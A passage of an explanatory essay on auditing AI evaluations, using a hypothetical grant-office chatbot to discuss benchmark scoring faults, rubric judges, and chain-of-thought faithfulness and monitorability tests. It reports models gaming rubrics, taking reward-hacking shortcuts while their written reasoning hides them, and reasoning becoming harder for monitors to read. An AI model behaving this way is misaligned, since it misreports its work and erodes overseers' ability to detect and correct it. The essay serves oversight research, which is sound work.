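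| Calculating the score | The formula ignores unreadable answers | 100.0% instead of 0.2% |

GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% rather than zero because the scoring program found a few correct letters in the error messages. Gemma-4 scored 100.0% because it gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%, which doesn't measure what the model knows either. With the faults corrected, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

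Anyone who read the raw answers would have noticed most of these faults within minutes. Suppliers should therefore save the raw answers, along with the prompt, the settings and the answer that the program extracted. An auditor can apply a different extraction rule or denominator to the same answers, and any change in the score must come from the new rule or denominator. If the auditor changes the prompt or the length limit, the model has to answer again, so some of the change in the score may be due to chance.

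Berriche and colleagues also ran all the benchmarks with more uniform settings. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On one benchmark, the old and new rankings were negatively correlated (−0.47), although it has only 100 questions. They don't present their settings as the only correct ones, since some choices, such as whether to give partial credit, depend on what the benchmark is for.

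### Does the score predict anything?

A metric can pass all these checks and still be useless for the decision someone wants to base on it. The auditor should therefore use evidence from outside the pipeline to test the metric's construct validity, meaning whether the ten criteria capture deception. For the chatbot, the auditor could check whether applicants whose conversations failed the rubric later made more mistakes on their forms than other applicants with similar questions.

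The 82% also applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. Microsoft's scenarios deliberately put pressure on the system, so the share of deceptive conversations among ordinary users could be much lower. More test scenarios would make the 82% estimate more precise, but the auditor needs a sample of real conversations to estimate the share among ordinary users.

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) at Amazon tested whether rubric scores predict which of two answers people prefer. Judges chose the preferred answer 65.0% of the time with the original rubrics and 68.6% after the team kept only criteria on which preferred answers usually scored higher. Length, for example, may clearly distinguish two answers but fail this test because people prefer the longer one only about half the time. Even with the improved rubrics, judges chose the wrong answer in almost a third of pairs,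 compared with half for random guessing.

Scores that work well for training may still be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues used judges' scores to train small models on medical and scientific questions. Scores from 0 to 10 for each criterion produced better models than yes/no verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of eight with the larger judge. Yet that judge's 0-to-10 scores matched the reference labels less often than its yes/no verdicts did. Training depends on telling similar answers apart, and yes/no verdicts produce many ties. A supplier therefore can't cite successful training as proof that the judge's scores are accurate, especially since the trained models were themselves evaluated by another model using a rubric.

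### What a list of criteria costs

Separate criteria are useful mainly because they let an auditor make the checks described above. They can also improve the total score. In the experiments with graph-structured rubrics, scoring the criteria separately and combining the scores with a program produced exact matches more often than a single overall score did, by 3.5 to 9.3 percentage points. But a list of criteria also has drawbacks, which are easy to overlook because the result seems so orderly.

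A judge that scores answers against a rubric may overlook whatever the rubric leaves out. The rubric for the chatbot might cover accuracy, sources and tone but not whether a frightened tenant could understand the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that those written by language models tend to favour surface features such as format and length over feasibility and safety. A bad rubric can also make a judge less accurate than it would be without one. In one experiment the survey cites, GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time, which is below chance, with a carelessly generated one.

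The survey also cites a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some standard of quality that scores on those criteria don't correlate with. This is a reason not to use one rubric for every task. It has little bearing on a chatbot that answers questions about a single grant, where the office can write down most of what matters.

Overlapping criteria count the same fault more than once. If the chatbot invents a court ruling and repeats it when the user objects, it can fail Microsoft's criteria for false statements, fabricated evidence and giving way to pressure. This makes no difference under the rule that one failure is enough, but in a plain average of ten criteria, one invented ruling would lower the score by three points out of ten. When one criterion presupposes another, an answer can also get credit it doesn't deserve. It could earn credit for citing a source and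 for explaining it clearly even though the source doesn't exist. A rule that gives no credit for the explanation unless the source is real would prevent this.

Long lists of scores also look more precise than they are. The cybersecurity benchmarks include 23 tasks, but a statistical analysis found that a single dimension accounts for 95% of the variation in scores. The tasks mostly separate strong models from weak ones, so a profile with 23 entries would tempt readers to see specialities that may not exist.

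The last problem arises when developers train a system to satisfy the list. Roy and colleagues tested how easily rubrics could be exploited by having one model write answers designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. A second model scored the answers, and a third, which was not given the scores, checked whether they did violate that purpose. With the original rubrics, 46.4% of the attempts succeeded. The team then added clauses to the rubrics, such as limits on the score and descriptions of what not to reward, which cut the figure to 36.0%. Agreement between judges hardly changed (0.531 before and 0.519 after), so an auditor who measured only agreement would have missed both the weakness and the improvement.

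Developers can also add criteria during training as the system finds new loopholes, or combine rubric scores with tests that don't depend on a judge's opinion, such as checking whether a program runs. The grant office can't assume its supplier took either step. The auditor should ask whether the supplier trained the chatbot on the same rubric that produced the 82%. If so, the score is weak evidence of honesty, and the auditor needs new scenarios, some criteria the supplier hasn't seen, and people to read a sample of the conversations with perfect scores.

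## Auditing written reasoning as an intermediate record

Suppose the grant office's supplier replaces both stages with a single language model, which reads the file, writes out its reasoning and then decides. For case 0417, the tenant with three months of unpaid rent, it might write: "The landlord's letter lists three unpaid months. However, the tenant paid €600 last week and seems to be managing, so the grant is not justified." Researchers call such text a chain of thought. It contains far more detail than "yes, no, no", and an auditor can see at once that the policy has no criterion about whether a tenant "seems to be managing".

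But the text is harder to audit than three named variables. It has no fixed vocabulary, so the model may write "in arrears" in one file and "somewhat behind" in another, and the auditor can't count errors until someone decides whether these mean the same thing. Most sentences also have no reference value. Reviewers can check the three unpaid months against the letter, but they have no document to check whether the tenant is managing, or whether the payment influenced the model. The model also still has the whole file when it decides, so the decision may not depend on the text at all.

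### Faithfulness and monitorability

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a reader can predict or detect it from the text. Suppose the model refuses applicants from one district and writes "seems to be managing" each time. An auditor who notices the pattern can use the phrase to find the affected cases, even though it isn't the real reason for the refusals. Conversely, a faithful account of a complicated income calculation may contain a mistake that no clerk would spot.

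In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. They count a reasoning step as faithful only if the model's internal activity encodes the step's content and this encoding contributes to the answer. They define monitorability relative to a particular kind of reader, who has to beat a simple baseline on new cases.

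In their first experiment, the model DeepSeek-14B analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers found an internal pattern associated with text that identifies a flaw, and suppressed it in 59 tasks. The model's verdict changed in 15 of them, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns (p = 0.051). This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning is related to the answer.

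A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, but it matched the human grade only 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. For analyses from two larger models, the jury matched the human grade 56% and 55% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it 65% and 62% of the time. Among the analyses from all three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. In one case, it unanimously accepted a claim that hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text stop at the same character.

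The 42% doesn't apply to ordinary cases, because the researchers deliberately included many cases that a monitor had got wrong. But a second human expert, given the same material as the jury, agreed moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.56), while the jury's agreement with either expert was about 0.15. The task was therefore difficult but possible, and the jury may have failed at it for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

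The second experiment used 398 multiple-choice questions. When the researchers added a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong option, DeepSeek-14B chose that option 112 times. In 48 of these cases, it had answered correctly without the hint. GPT-5.4 then read the reasoning, the answer and the answer key for 22 selected cases, half of them influenced by the hint, and classified all 22 correctly.

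But a rule that ignored the written reasoning and used only the final answer did equally well, because every influenced case ended in the professor's answer and every other case in the right one. The reasoning mentioned the professor in 73% of the cases examined, but a mention doesn't show what part the hint played in the computation. Seven attempts to find a compact part of the network that controlled the effect failed. Li and colleagues conclude only that nobody has shown the reasoning to be faithful, not that it was unfaithful.

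The first experiment is harder to interpret than the second because its evidence for faithfulness is very weak, but both results are useful warnings for the grant auditor. If a reviewer who reads the model's reasoning finds 30 wrong refusals, the auditor should check how many a second reviewer finds with only the file and the decision. If the second reviewer also finds 30, the reasoning did not help the first reviewer find more.

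### Inserting a cue

A cue test adds a detail to the input that should not affect the answer, then checks whether the written reasoning mentions it when the answer changes. The auditor might add a note saying "a colleague thinks this should be refused" to copies of 100 approved files. Suppose 20 approvals turn into refusals, and the reasoning mentions the note in 12 of them. If repeated runs without the note hardly ever change a decision, the other eight cases are good evidence that the reasoning leaves out something that affected the decision.

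The 12 mentions are weaker evidence that the reasoning is faithful. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instructs its judge model to look for "any reference to a professor" when the cue is a professor's opinion. A text that mentions the professor only to dismiss the opinion could count as a mention, even if the opinion decided the answer.

Results also depend heavily on the cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An auditor who tested only harmful hints would have thought the model acknowledged nearly all hints. A cue test also can't detect an influence that nobody thought to insert, such as the landlord's name.

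*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) asked a small model to judge who was in the wrong in personal disputes, with or without a cue in the form of a line giving an expert's opinion. As a second measurement, the researchers restarted the model 50 times from each step of its reasoning to estimate how that step changed the likely outcome. This can identify the step that settled the answer, which may differ from the one a reader would have picked.

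### Changing the reasoning itself

An auditor can also alter a step and let the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which someone with five apples buys three more. The researchers change the three to a seven in the model's reasoning, so the total becomes 12. The model may do one of the following:

- It carries on with 12, so the later reasoning depends on the altered step.
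- It carries on with eight as if nothing had changed, so it evidently didn't use that step.
- It points out that the question says three and corrects the total. It has noticed the step, but the test doesn't show whether it would have relied on a correct one.

The last outcome is likely in the grant office. If the auditor changes "three unpaid months" to "no unpaid months", the landlord's letter is still in the file, and a good model should detect the contradiction.

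Removing steps avoids some of this difficulty. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes steps and also compares the model's accuracy with and without written reasoning. It calls the reasoning "genuine" if writing it out raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points and more than 20% of the steps are necessary. If accuracy rises that much but few steps are necessary, the reasoning is "scaffolding", and if neither condition holds, it is "decorative". The thresholds are conventions, and a model near one of them could change category by chance.

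Deleting one sentence at a time can also miss steps that matter. If two sentences mention the arrears, deleting either one may change nothing, just as correcting either of two variables was enough to repair some of the grant decisions. The auditor should therefore delete related sentences together and delete unrelated ones as a control.

Even a clear result shows only how the text affects the answer, not why the model wrote it. Suppose the tenant's district leads the model to write that the tenant "seems to be managing", and the model then refuses because of that sentence. Deleting the sentence would reverse the decision, which shows that the sentence mattered, but the reasoning never mentions the district. The auditor would have to change the district in the file to detect its influence.

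### Rewording the reasoning

A paraphrase test checks whether the exact wording of the reasoning carries information that a reader can't see, as the decimals of a concept score can. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) have another language model reword the reasoning while keeping its meaning and approximate length. The original model then continues from the reworded version.

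If a model performs worse when its written reasoning is paraphrased, the wording may have mattered in a way the meaning doesn't explain. The paraphrase may also have lost a number or a "not", so a person should compare some of the paraphrases with the originals. If performance doesn't drop, the exact words probably weren't essential. But a model that ignores its reasoning would also pass, so this test is informative only when removing the reasoning lowers performance.

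The tests check for different faults, and *Lie to Me* cites evidence that measures of faithfulness disagree even on the same data. An auditor should report the results separately instead of averaging them into one faithfulness score.

Li and colleagues propose that, for each conclusion, the auditor list the links it needs, such as model to text, text to answer, and text to reader, and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their study of the professor's hints, they consider it justified to use GPT-5.4 to flag influenced answers in similar cases, but not to show students the reasoning as an account of how the model got its answer. Until someone edits the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, they accept only conditionally that the answer is based on it.

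### Does the model need to write anything down?

Most language models are transformers, and their design gives a reason to expect written reasoning to be informative on hard tasks. A transformer performs a limited number of sequential steps for each word it produces. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text.

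The amount of reasoning that models can do without writing it down is growing quickly. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they anticipated. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, the report found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* separately puts Astra's limit at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though it calls its estimates rough.

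These times are for mathematics problems and don't transfer directly to grant files. But a clerk can probably decide a simple case in less than 40 minutes, so the auditor shouldn't assume that a strong model needs its written reasoning to decide one.

Reading the reasoning can still help a great deal. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that monitors' detection rate for unauthorised side tasks rose by more than 50 percentage points when they had access to GPT-5's reasoning. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may explain the difference, but monitors also caught Claude very often without any reasoning. A summary can leave out hesitations and changes of mind, so the grant auditor should ask for the original text.

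The office can also choose a model that is easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons longer can match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power overall.

### What developers disclose

A grant office can't run most of these tests on a supplier's model without help, so it depends partly on what developers publish. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) chose five indicators from 21 candidates, checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026, and gave all three companies the same grades.

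| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Original reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, for qualified outsiders | partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4 | partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of cue, perturbation and paraphrase tests, before and after the later stages of training | partial |
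| Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses | partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone | full |

A "partial" grade covers a wide range of evidence, from results on a single task to a research paper separate from the model's official documentation. Google DeepMind, for example, gets a partial grade for faithfulness although its safety reports don't cover faithfulness systematically. The companies also define and measure the indicators differently, mostly with private tests, so a buyer can't use the published scores to rank their models.

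Davies and Bearman want outsiders to have the original reasoning because outsiders can't check the other scores without it. Developers have reasons to refuse, since competitors could train their own models on the reasoning and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Limiting access to qualified evaluators, as METR's pilot risk assessment did, reduces both problems.

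Disclosing that a model's reasoning has become harder to monitor doesn't prevent the decline. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and released the model anyway. The Stack quotes the company as saying that Astra's shorter reasoning often omits or weakens "the evidence the monitor needs". Disclosure does at least let buyers choose another model or rely more on checks that don't use the reasoning.

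### When training changes the record

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training accident at Google. A penalty meant to stop a model from earning high training scores without doing the task as intended was accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well.

The penalty changed the model's written reasoning more than its behavior. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, according to a further figure from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

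If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, every 1,000 at the start would have become 1,260 by the end, and the number left unmentioned would have risen from 112 to about 459. An auditor who counted only the suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

This was one small training run, not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But Google also did a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the process that set the penalty, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause of the drop. The reasoning also remained useful, since nearly two thirds of the shortcuts were still mentioned in it at the end.

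Less direct pressure on the text may have a similar effect. Sid Black and colleagues (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models on programming tasks that allowed shortcuts. In some runs they added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its earlier output. Those models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described genuine attempts to solve the problem. The penalty may have preserved the models' earlier way of writing while the reward changed their behaviour.

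Rewarding a record for how it looks can therefore make it less informative, because changing the record may be easier than changing the behaviour. The grant office could cause this by fining the supplier each time the model's reasoning mentions an applicant's district. The supplier might then train the model until its reasoning no longer mentions the district, even if the district still affects decisions. The office would do better to change the district in copies of real files, count how many decisions change, and base any fine on that number.

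The auditor should also ask the supplier whether training ever rewarded or penalized the reasoning. Davies and Bearman point out that outsiders often can't verify such information and that developers treat it as commercially sensitive. Unless the supplier can prove its answer, the auditor should list that answer in the scope statement among the things taken on trust.
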